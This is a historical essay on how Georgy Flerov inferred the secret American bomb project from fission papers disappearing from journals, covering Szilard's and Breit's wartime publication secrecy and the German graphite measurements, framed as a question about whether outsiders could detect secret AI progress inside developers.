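# How the Soviet Union detected the Manhattan Project, and what this suggests about detecting secret AI progress

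## Fission research before the silence, and the question about AI

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked for new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and found none. According to The New York Review of Books, which draws on the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, he correctly inferred from their absence that the United States had a secret project. Soviet spies had reported the British part of the work some months before. The episode raises the question of whether outsiders could tell that a company or state was secretly speeding up its AI research from what had stopped appearing in public.

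The gap meant something to Flerov only because so much had filled the journals before it.

### The physics

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium, which releases energy and neutrons. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. If the neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, they start a chain reaction. How the reaction develops depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that split another nucleus. After *n* rounds, a single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if *k* is exactly 1, as in a power reactor, and grows if *k* is above 1. If *k* were 2, some eighty rounds would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium, which in a bomb would take about a millionth of a second.

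Natural uranium makes this difficult. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split easily. One solution is to add a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The other is to enrich the uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, which is laborious because the two isotopes are chemically the same.

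A uranium bomb needs enough highly enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The smallest such amount is called the critical mass. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of uranium but escape through its surface, so a lump that is too small loses too many of them to keep the reaction going. A plutonium bomb does not require enrichment. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it turns within days into plutonium, a heavier element that also fissions and that chemists can separate from the remaining uranium. In 1940, no published calculations yet included plutonium.

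### An open field

By mid-1940, a diligent reader could have pieced together nearly all of this from journals, except the part about plutonium. A bibliography posted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books (2015) indicates how far the work had spread. In 1939, Cocconi wrote on fission in the Italian *Nuovo Cimento* and Bradt in the Swiss *Helvetica Physica Acta*. Brostrøm, Bøggild and Lauritsen, working in Copenhagen, published their cloud-chamber studies of fission fragments in the American *Physical Review* in the second half of 1940, after Germany had occupied Denmark. Karl Darrow of Bell Telephone Laboratories surveyed the subject for non-specialists in *Science*. In Germany, Bothe and Flammersfeld published a paper on uranium in *Naturwissenschaften* as late as 1941.

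Few of these people thought they were giving away a weapon. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer, but nuclear physicists thought it so remote that the next generation would build it, if anyone did. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that one group, led by the Hungarian émigré Leo Szilard, tried that spring to restrict what others could learn about chain reactions, but failed at first.

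Soviet physicists followed all this closely, and by the end of the decade they relied mostly on journals to do so. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes five Soviet conferences on the nucleus between 1933 and 1940. Paul Dirac and Frédéric Joliot attended the first, and Wolfgang Pauli and Rudolf Peierls the second, in 1937. No foreigners came to the next two, including the one in Kharkov in November 1939, where 120 physicists heard Alexander Leipunsky review the work on fission. This reliance on journals is part of why a later change in them could be so striking to a Soviet reader.

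They also contributed to the research. According to the same history, the country had about a hundred nuclear researchers before the war, most of them at five institutes. The most important group here was Igor Kurchatov's at the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, and Flerov was his student. In 1939 Flerov and Lev Rusinov measured how many neutrons a fission releases, which *k* depends on. They got about three, days after Joliot's team in Paris got a similar figure.

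Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak then discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being struck by neutrons. They detected it with an ionisation chamber, a device that registers the electrical trace of a passing fragment. Cosmic rays might have produced the same signal, so Kurchatov insisted on a control. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), the two men repeated the experiment at night in the Dynamo station of the Moscow metro, where the ground overhead screened out the rays. They announced the result in a letter to the *Physical Review* in 1940, so Flerov knew the American literature as a contributor. The letter drew no comment, which JF Ptak Science Books attributes to official caution about anything related to a bomb. That may be so, but readers could also have overlooked a short letter in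 the summer that France fell.

Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, at the Institute of Chemical Physics, worked out the theory. Their papers of 1939 and 1940 set out the conditions for controlled and explosive chain reactions. In 1941 they estimated the critical mass for a bomb at 10 kilograms, but the German invasion prevented the paper's publication. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway points out that they based this estimate on a paper about critical mass by Peierls, a refugee in Birmingham, who had published it in a Cambridge journal after wondering whether he should. Peierls and Frisch used the same paper for their secret memorandum of 1940, in which they told the British government that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. The two groups therefore reached similar estimates from the same open publication,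 although their countries shared nothing on the subject.

At the fifth conference, in Moscow in November 1940, Kurchatov told his colleagues that a chain reaction was possible in principle. He thought it could be achieved using either ordinary uranium with heavy water as the moderator, or enriched uranium with ordinary water. He thought carbon might also work as a moderator, but he did not know whether it absorbed few enough neutrons.

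### A newspaper cutting and a commission

Little of this had yet interested anyone in government. A newspaper article helped to change that, at least within the Academy of Sciences. In May 1940 *The New York Times* published "Vast Power Source in Atomic Energy Opened by Science", by its science reporter William Laurence, about uranium-235, small samples of which American physicists had just isolated. Science News' *Will Atomic Power Release Come as Gigantic Explosion?* (1940) appeared the same month. In August a New Zealand newspaper was still repeating the *Times* account, under the heading *New Chemical*, with the claim that a pound of uranium-235 could do the work of five million pounds of coal.

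Vladimir Vernadsky, the 77-year-old geochemist who had founded the country's Radium Institute, received a copy of the article in Moscow by post from his son at Yale. The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of Holloway's book, credits the article with alerting Russian physicists to the danger that German scientists might be working on a bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) goes further, claiming that Soviet researchers learned of the advancing American and German programmes only through this article. That is too strong if it means the science, which they had discussed at length in Kharkov six months earlier. The article added a reason to think that other countries were in a hurry.

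Vernadsky acted on it quickly. With his former pupils Vitaly Khlopin and Alexander Fersman, he wrote to the Academy and to senior officials. They warned of German and American dominance (Mellor, 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). They argued above all for ore, of which the country had almost none. The Academy's governing body heard Vernadsky on 17 July, and he came away gloomy. He wrote in his diary that day that most of those present did not grasp the historical meaning of the moment, and he wondered whether he was mistaken himself (quoted in Kuzmin, 2013, *Vladimir I. Vernadsky and his role in resolution of challenges of nuclear*).

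On 30 July 1940 the Academy set up the Commission on the Uranium Problem, chaired by Khlopin, with Vernadsky and Abram Ioffe as deputies and Kurchatov and Khariton among its fourteen members. Its plan that October, which *Атомная эра* prints, covered the mechanism of fission, the possibility of a chain reaction in natural uranium, methods of separating the isotopes, volatile uranium compounds (which some of those methods require) and the search for ore. The plan was sensible, but the commission had hardly any means to carry it out. Mellor reports that it had 1.5 tons of uranium to work with by the end of 1940. It needed more to find a practical use for the metal, but could not justify mining more until it had found one.

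Mellor also notes that the Soviet Union had no counterpart to the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. Moscow had just signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, and Soviet scientists mostly thought the uses of fission were far off.

### Maslov's letter

The closest thing to such a warning came a year and a half later from Viktor Maslov, a young physicist at the Kharkov institute who had none of Einstein's standing. On 17 October 1940, he and Vladimir Shpinel had sent the Defence Commissariat's inventions office an application for a uranium bomb, which Maslov himself marked "Secret".

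The application, *Claim for the Invention of V. Maslov and V. Shpinel* (1940), addresses a real difficulty. A bomb-maker has to keep the uranium in pieces below the critical mass and then join them, but the reaction starts as the pieces approach each other and can spoil the explosion before they meet. Zeldovich and Khariton had doubted in print that anyone could join them fast enough. Maslov and Shpinel proposed a sphere divided into pyramid-shaped cells, with neutron-absorbing walls that a conventional explosive would blow away in under a thousandth of a second.

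Early in 1941 Maslov bypassed the reviewers and wrote to the Defence Commissar, Marshal Timoshenko. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), he bases his case on recent research, most of it published abroad. He says enrichment is the only missing step, mentions a centrifuge that he, Shpinel and their colleague Fritz Lange had designed for it, and asks for a uranium laboratory where physicists could work with engineers, chemists and military specialists.

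Khlopin, as the leading expert, gave the decisive opinion on the inventions. It survives in the Wilson Center's *Conclusion of Radium Institute of Academy of Sciences on Invention of UIPhT* (1940), though the archive's cover page has the wrong year and the letter is dated 17 April 1941. He wanted models of the centrifuges built but dismissed the bomb as largely fantasy. The applicants had praised the radioactive products as odourless poisons, and Khlopin replied that harmful amounts would turn the air to ozone, which anyone could smell. He thought a chain reaction, if it ever worked, would be better used to drive aircraft engines. Yet in the same letter he estimated that a chain reaction would need between half a kilogram and five kilograms of pure uranium-235. He had no idea that anyone could obtain kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet plan for 1941 was half a ton of ordinary uranium salts.

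The inventions office refused all the applications, and the government took no decision on the letter. In *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev*, Shpinel (2002) argued that accepting the applications would have let Soviet work start two years earlier. Goncharov and Ryabev, historians of the Soviet bomb, held that the design could not have worked, because no wall thin enough would have stopped the neutrons. They are probably right about the walls, but Maslov had asked Timoshenko for a laboratory, and experiments there would have revealed the problem. Maslov died of wounds in a Baku hospital in 1942, and the military issued the inventors' certificates in December 1946, sixteen months after Hiroshima.

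Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. The institutes moved east, the physicists went to the front or to war work, and Soviet research on fission almost stopped.

### Secret AI acceleration

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. Secret AI acceleration is a large, undisclosed speed-up of AI progress inside a company or state project, driven by AI doing AI research. Internal deployment makes secret acceleration possible because a developer can use its best system to design the next one without selling it or showing it to outsiders.

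People who discuss secret AI progress turn to the Soviet case because the two fields seem to have started out alike. AI, like nuclear physics, developed as a field that published nearly everything, and then a few organisations gained both the means to go much further and reasons to keep quiet about it. Flerov's method is appealing because it required no agents or inside access, only a library and a good sense of what it should have contained. If the method worked for AI, anyone who reads the literature could monitor the leading developers.

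An outsider may want to know whether a secret project exists, how it works, or how fast it is moving, and the evidence for each may come from different sources. Khlopin wrote in his letter that he had heard the United States and Germany were working hard on uranium, so he had at least hearsay evidence that such work existed. Open journals had taught him and his colleagues a lot about the method. He had no evidence about the pace, so he relied on his own sense of how hard enrichment was. That guess, more than any gap in the physics, led to the rejection of Maslov's bomb proposal.

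## How fission papers disappeared from journals, 1939–1942

Leo Szilard wanted to keep research on chain reactions out of the journals years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. In 1935, as Weart recounts, he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results privately instead of publishing them. He had already applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien and suspected him of wanting money from the patent. They also thought his reaction could not work, and they were right about the elements he was then considering.

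### Szilard and Joliot, February to April 1939

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard was living there without a job and spending his time with the physicists at Columbia University. He proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was more careful to assume that one would happen.

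On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and this might lead to bombs that would be very dangerous in the hands of certain governments. Physicists might therefore have to stop publishing on the subject, and he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. The French waited some weeks for Szilard's cable, concluded that he had dropped the idea, and reported in *Nature* in mid-March that fission does release neutrons.

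The Columbia group had just found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the journal hold them. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go with the majority. When the French note arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. He also thought Joliot would have to stop publishing if Columbia kept withholding its papers, because the Americans could read Joliot's results but he could not read theirs.

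At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris. Authors would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to a discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. The campaigners quickly won over Niels Bohr, a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Two prominent British physicists also agreed and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate, but the campaigners still needed the French to join.

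Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because a news agency had told the American press about the Carnegie group's neutrons in February. This was a misunderstanding, since those neutrons emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

The American government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, issued in August 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. It also lists Fermi among the campaigners, though Szilard would not have counted him as one. Weart, who had access to both Szilard's and Joliot's papers, found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he needed to be first so that he could raise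 money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, or that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from the Germans. They might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

Their next paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April and gave a figure of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction looked easier than it was. Within days, according to Badash and colleagues, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry, and two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about an explosive. The education ministry held a conference on 29 April, and its chairman banned the export of uranium compounds. By 26 April, a minister in London was asking for all the Belgian uranium that Britain could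 get.

Szilard's pact might have delayed these programmes, but it would hardly have kept Soviet physicists from learning how many neutrons each fission releases, since Flerov and Rusinov measured the number in Leningrad within days of the French.

### Europe stops publishing and America does not

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began to withhold work on fission and anything else of possible military use. Szilard had failed to bring about this secrecy in Europe, but now governments wanted the work and an enemy might read it. In Germany the Army Ordnance Office took charge of uranium research. Physicists sent it their reports, and it passed them on to those who needed to know.

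Fission publishing declined abruptly in 1939. In June, Siegfried Flügge of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin could still publish a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But Badash and colleagues note that fewer fission papers appeared in the last months of the year, and that American physicists could see the Germans were holding theirs back. These Americans therefore inferred secrecy from missing papers more than two years before Flerov did. By April 1940 they also had a report that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had switched to uranium research. Some German work still appeared later, such as Bothe and Flammersfeld's uranium paper of 1941.

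The United States was neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. President Roosevelt had set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and Szilard asked it to organise secrecy. He suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, for whom an unpublished paper was a real loss. The committee did nothing. At its meeting in late April 1940, an admiral who was attending suggested that the scientists could censor themselves.

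### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had a seat on a division of the National Research Council, a body of scientists attached to the National Academy of Sciences. In the spring of 1940, after discussing the matter at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, he proposed to the division a committee to vet papers before publication. He recalled that some members were sceptical in an interview with the historian Spencer Weart, AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975). He gave his own subcommittee the subject of isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and he left Szilard off the list of advisers because some people were prejudiced against him.

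A paper in the *Physical Review* on 15 June settled the argument. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported that uranium-238 turns into a new element, neptunium, after absorbing a neutron, which is the first step towards plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission, but others did, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

Breit wrote to the journal editors proposing a procedure much like Szilard's. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually mailed it to the other members (among them Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey) and then told the editor their decision. They approved harmless papers for publication. The rest went only to a small number of researchers, and Breit promised the authors that their work would eventually be published with its original date. According to Weart, American censorship of fission research was complete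 within a few weeks.

Scientists who had resisted Szilard accepted this readily. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. France was collapsing as he wrote, and members of Joliot's team were on their way to England. The usual objection, that someone abroad would publish first and take the credit, was now much weaker because the most likely rivals had stopped publishing too.

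No law or official order required the arrangement. The government knew of it through Briggs, a government official, but he took part as one reader among several. The arrangement was still nominally running in June 1945, but *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today's review of Alex Wellerstein's history of the subject, describes how the Manhattan Project's formal secrecy soon superseded it.

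### What the physicists held back

Szilard had started by withholding a paper of his own. In February 1940 he finished long calculations for a nuclear reactor, found a strong chance that one would work, and sent the paper to the *Physical Review* with a request not to print it. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back his thesis, which was already in proof, on how uranium absorbs neutrons.

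Late in May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a short paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". In it, Turner predicted that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into the element now called plutonium, and that plutonium would fission. He did not realise that this was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official secrecy scheme that did not yet exist. Turner then asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

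Turner was right. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues submitted a letter reporting that bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, had produced neptunium, some of which seemed to decay into plutonium, then known only as element 94. A second letter, in March, confirmed this. Neither letter appeared in print until April 1946. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the editor John Tate listed 18 withheld letters and articles when he prepared them for release. That is a small number, but anyone who had read the Berkeley paper of June 1940 would have expected a follow-up on what neptunium turns into, and none came.

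The worst quarrel was over a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determines whether graphite can serve as a moderator. Anderson and Fermi made the measurement in the spring of 1940 and found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the physicist and dean who oversaw the group, had earlier judged secrecy hopeless, but this time he asked Fermi to keep the value secret, and Fermi did.

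### The carbon result and German graphite

Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement, got too high a value, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. If they had seen Fermi's figure, they might have realized that theirs was wrong.

Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as a cross-section, an effective target area. Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's cross-section as 3.0 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). The open literature gave only an upper limit of about 10 millibarns, from a 1937 Copenhagen experiment. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in the German project, calculated that a reactor could work with carbon only if the value was below 7.8. The published limit was therefore too loose to settle whether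 a carbon reactor could work, but Anderson and Fermi's unpublished measurement appeared to show that it could.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the German measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They let neutrons spread through a tightly packed sphere of graphite from the Siemens works and measured the diffusion length *L*, which reflects how far neutrons travel before a nucleus absorbs them. The absorption cross-section follows from

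σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering, in which the neutron bounces off. With *L* at 36 centimetres, this gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To find how much of that was due to impurities, they burned a sample and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. That left 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1, and Bothe concluded that carbon would hardly do unless someone enriched the uranium.

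*Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work, gives Bothe's diffusion length for graphite as about 35 centimetres, against a correct value of about 50. The error is usually called a blunder, but *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes Rudolf Peierls's view that Bothe measured correctly, on graphite with impurities too slight for chemists to detect. The main impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon. Some of the boron escaped as vapour when Bothe burned the sample, so the ash made the graphite seem purer than it was.

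Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and recalculated the experiment with modern data. They found that Bothe and Fermi had both relied on a scattering value about a fifth too low, from a measurement made at Columbia in 1935. Fermi's 3.0 millibarns is close to the modern figure almost certainly because of errors in his method, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. The recalculation also yields the quality of each side's graphite:

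| Graphite | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGS/AGX, American commercial grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, American | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for Fermi's reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

At 7.7 millibarns, the Siemens graphite was so near Höcker's limit that a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. It was also the purest carbon that German industry made in quantity. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and then had to use worse material. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They were able to continue because of an exceptionally clean coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, with which Fermi brought *k* to 0.995 in May 1942, just short of a self-sustaining reaction.

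The Germans also found the boron without American help, when Wilhelm Hanle suggested it in April 1941, three months after Bothe's test. When the army reviewed the uranium work in February 1942, its experts acknowledged that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had measured, but they rejected it because they thought purer graphite was practically impossible to make. A former Siemens manager told Heisenberg after the war that the firm could have supplied better graphite for scientific purposes. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite treated with heat, which removes most minerals but leaves the boron.

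*The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009), a blog article from The Velvet Rocket, attributes the choice to cost, since the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway could supply enough heavy water for the early stages fairly cheaply. A blog is weak evidence, but the army's review also suggests this explanation. Norwegian output had risen from 20 litres a year to a ton, and preparations were under way to expand it to four or five tons.

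The Germans would still have learned something from Fermi's number. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns from theory, and an American measurement that agreed with his prediction would have made Bothe look for impurities at once. Fermi's number might have mattered most in mid-1940. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, think Germany might have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had launched a determined project by then. They also argue that Germany never started a bomb project. A better figure for carbon would not have led Germany to start one or provided the coke. Weart's claim is therefore probably too strong for Germany.

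Secrecy may have hindered the Soviet physicists more. In November 1940 Kurchatov still did not know whether carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator, while Fermi had known, or thought he knew, for half a year.

The Germans also held back their own figure for carbon. Bothe's paper came out only in September 1944, with a note that "external reasons" had delayed it. But in 1942 a German physicist compiling neutron data for a German journal had mistakenly printed Heisenberg's theoretical value for carbon, a nearly correct 3 millibarns, and credited it to Bothe.

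### Thin journals in 1942

By the time America entered the war in December 1941, editors were sending Breit almost no papers to censor, because most physicists had gone into war work and stopped writing for journals. Gaylord Harnwell, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 1946 that free research in nuclear physics "ceased abruptly in 1941" (quoted in Physics Today, 2012).

The popular press reported the change openly. A short item in TIME announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, to keep data of even indirect military value from the enemy. TIME said the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little new work was free of secrecy. It also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret.

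TIME's archive gives no date for the item, but it probably dates from early 1942. It describes other journals as only beginning to shrink, whereas TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942), which refers back to the issue of 4 May, reports that technical journals had shrunk by up to half. If the item came first, the *Physical Review* had already shrunk by the spring of 1942.

The longer TIME article also reported that nearly three in four American physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year earlier. Speakers at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore read 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more. Much of what the journals still printed was a year old, so even the thinner issues made science look more active than it was. Fermi was by then building his reactor at the University of Chicago, and TIME reported that scientists there were filing their research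 in code while FBI agents loitered on the campus.

Two kinds of silence therefore overlapped in the journals that reached Moscow. From the summer of 1940, fission papers disappeared from the *Physical Review* while papers on the rest of physics kept appearing. This was a selective silence, in which papers on one subject, or by one group of authors, disappear while neighbouring work is still published. During 1941 and 1942, papers on much of the rest of physics became scarcer too, for reasons that mostly had nothing to do with uranium.

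Breit's reviewers judged each paper by what it would teach an enemy, which protected the technical details well. Turner's route to plutonium and Fermi's carbon value stayed out of print, and a foreign physicist could not have worked out either from their absence. But each paper the reviewers withheld made the subject's disappearance from journals more complete, and the authors were well known. Fermi, Szilard, Anderson, McMillan and Seaborg had all been writing about uranium or its products, and by 1942 a reader who knew the field, as Flerov did, could look for their next papers and find none.

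## What Flerov noticed and wrote, 1941–1942

Flerov searched American journals to see how other physicists had responded to the discovery of spontaneous fission, which he and Petrzhak had announced in the *Physical Review* in July 1940. He had seen no reaction before the war interrupted his work in physics. By the time he noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from the journals, he had already spent months urging his superiors to restart work on uranium.

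Much of this story comes from what Flerov recalled long afterwards. Many of these recollections appear in *Учёные ОИЯИ в Великой Отечественной войне* ("JINR Scientists in the Great Patriotic War"), a lecture from the museum of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, where Flerov later ran a laboratory. Documents from the time include a draft of a letter to Stalin, an article containing a bomb design, a few private letters and the decisions that released him from the army.

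### From Leningrad to Kazan

Flerov recalled that after the German invasion in June 1941, Kurchatov thought nuclear physics was too remote from the war to justify more effort. Kurchatov went to work on protecting warships from mines, and his younger colleagues had to decide where they could be most useful. In July Flerov volunteered for the Leningrad militia, which sent him to the Air Force Academy for a short course in servicing dive bombers. In August the academy moved to Yoshkar-Ola, a town north-west of Kazan.

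The cadets studied the Pe-2, a new bomber so fast that pilots often blacked out during a dive, and learned to maintain the automatic gear that then pulled the aircraft up. Flerov asked to go to the front, but his commanders refused. He pestered them for leave passes instead, and calculated chain reactions in the cold reading room of the Optical Institute.

Flerov recalled that his thoughts returned to nuclear physics after the German defeat outside Moscow, when he could see that the war would be long. This order of events cannot be quite right, because the Soviet counter-offensive began on 5 December, and by his own account his institute had already replied in November to a letter in which he urged it to resume uranium research at once.

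In these months Flerov was afraid of Germany. It had a long tradition in physics, a powerful industry, uranium, heavy water and gifted scientists. He thought that if anyone could make a bomb, it would be the Germans, ahead of the Americans, British or French.

The institute, by then in Kazan, invited him to explain his proposal. The army did not normally give ordinary soldiers individual travel orders, and getting him one took a week of negotiation and the personal guarantee of an officer, B. I. Brustin. Flerov remembered its wording: "Cadet Flerov is sent to the Academy of Sciences to discuss Cadet Flerov's proposal."

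The Dubna lecture dates his talk to 20 December 1941. Flerov remembered speaking to the "small Presidium" of the Academy, to an audience that included Abram Ioffe, who directed his institute, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. *Атомная эра* describes a talk at the institute's seminar. He may have spoken twice, or people may have remembered one meeting under two names.

His subject was chain reactions with fast neutrons, according to JINR's *Georgy Nikolaevich Flerov*. Fast neutrons are those that have not slowed down since leaving a splitting nucleus. A reactor can use a moderator to slow them, but in a bomb the uranium would fly apart before they slowed. Much of the Soviet discussion before the war had dealt with slow neutrons and power, so Flerov was asking his colleagues to consider a different problem.

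Isai Gurevich, a physicist in the audience, remembered the case as "very serious and well-grounded" and left thinking that uranium work should resume, according to National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Flerov recalled that the senior men agreed the case was serious, but told him that the research needed too many people and too much money, and that resuming it in the middle of such a war was quite impossible. He went back to his course, finished it just before the New Year and received the rank of technician-lieutenant.

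### The journals in Kazan and Voronezh

On his trip to Kazan, Flerov also visited a scientific library. According to the Dubna lecture, he found no mention of spontaneous fission in the English-language physics journals, but he did not have long to look.

The air force then posted him to the 90th Separate Reconnaissance Squadron, based first at Lugansk and then at Voronezh, south of Moscow. Nobody had evacuated Voronezh's university library, which still had American physics journals. He could not have reached Voronezh before January 1942, and he wrote to Stalin in April, so he must have visited the library between those months.

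Flerov later said he had hoped to find new articles on uranium fission and some response to his own work. He found neither. Britain and France were at war, so the absence of their papers was easier to understand, but he found nothing from American physicists either. He concluded that publication in the field had stopped, and he "sounded the alarm".

This scene relies on Flerov's memory, which was unreliable about places. When he reconstructed his April letter to Stalin at the end of 1988, he gave Yoshkar-Ola as the place of writing, although he had left it months before the letter's date. In the recollections that the lecture quotes, he also did not name the journals or issues he had looked at, which matters because a provincial library in wartime might have lacked the latest ones.

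A letter from May 1942 supports Flerov's main point. In it, Vitaly Khlopin, the chairman of the Academy's uranium commission, wrote that Western publications on the subject had almost ceased during the past year. Khlopin's "almost" is probably more accurate than Flerov's "none", since the American reviewers who vetted fission papers let harmless ones through.

In the popular version on Scientific Russia, Flerov came across the magazines by accident and noticed that the authors who used to write on nuclear questions had stopped publishing too. The claim that it was an accident contradicts his own account of why he went. The detail about the authors is plausible, since anyone looking for responses to a paper on fission would have looked for names such as Fermi's. But Flerov's quoted recollections mention only missing articles, so that detail may have been added later.

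### The unanswered letter of 1940

Flerov had good reason to expect a response. He and Petrzhak had reported a new kind of radioactivity based on a very faint signal, so physicists elsewhere were likely to want to repeat the experiment, if only to show that the result was wrong.

They published it as a letter to the editor in the *Physical Review* (volume 58, page 89). This may be why some accounts wrongly say it appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, which was founded only in 1958.

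The American weapons physicist Herbert York later wrote in *The Advisors* (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books) that the complete absence of an American reply was "one of the foundations which convinced the Soviets" that the United States was developing a bomb. His source was Igor Golovin, who became Kurchatov's deputy after the war.

Golovin was describing other people's thoughts long after the event, and York repeated his description. It fits Flerov, who looked for a reply in two cities, but not "the Soviets" in general. The physicists who heard Flerov in Kazan turned him down, and when Khlopin came to suspect secret work, he cited the general lack of publications.

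American censorship could have blocked a reply. The letter appeared within weeks of the start of Gregory Breit's scheme for vetting fission papers, so an American who confirmed the result would probably have had to submit the confirmation to Breit's reviewers. Whatever the reason, the lack of a reply mattered mostly because it led Flerov back to the journals, where he found the larger gap.

### The letters

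Flerov had started writing before he saw the Voronezh journals and carried on afterwards. His main appeals were these:

| Date | Addressee | Argument or request | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | His institute in Kazan | Resume uranium research at once | It led to the Kazan talk |
| November 1941 | Stalin | Text lost | No known result |
| Early 1942 | Kurchatov | Calculations and a bomb design | Kurchatov later used the design |
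| 1942 | Sergei Kaftanov | Resume work on a larger scale than before the war | Kaftanov received it |
| April 1942 | Stalin | Call a meeting on nuclear research | Original lost, draft survives |

He cannot have based the first two on what he found in the libraries. The missing papers therefore did not start his campaign, but the New York Review of Books, following Holloway, is right to say that they made him more determined.

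Flerov wrote to Kurchatov partly to win him back. Kurchatov had been away from Kazan when Flerov spoke there, and was still working for the navy. Flerov told a friend that the letter might help with the return of the "prodigal son". He wrote to another young physicist, Igor Panasyuk, that giving up the uranium problem was probably "our mistake", and above all Ioffe's.

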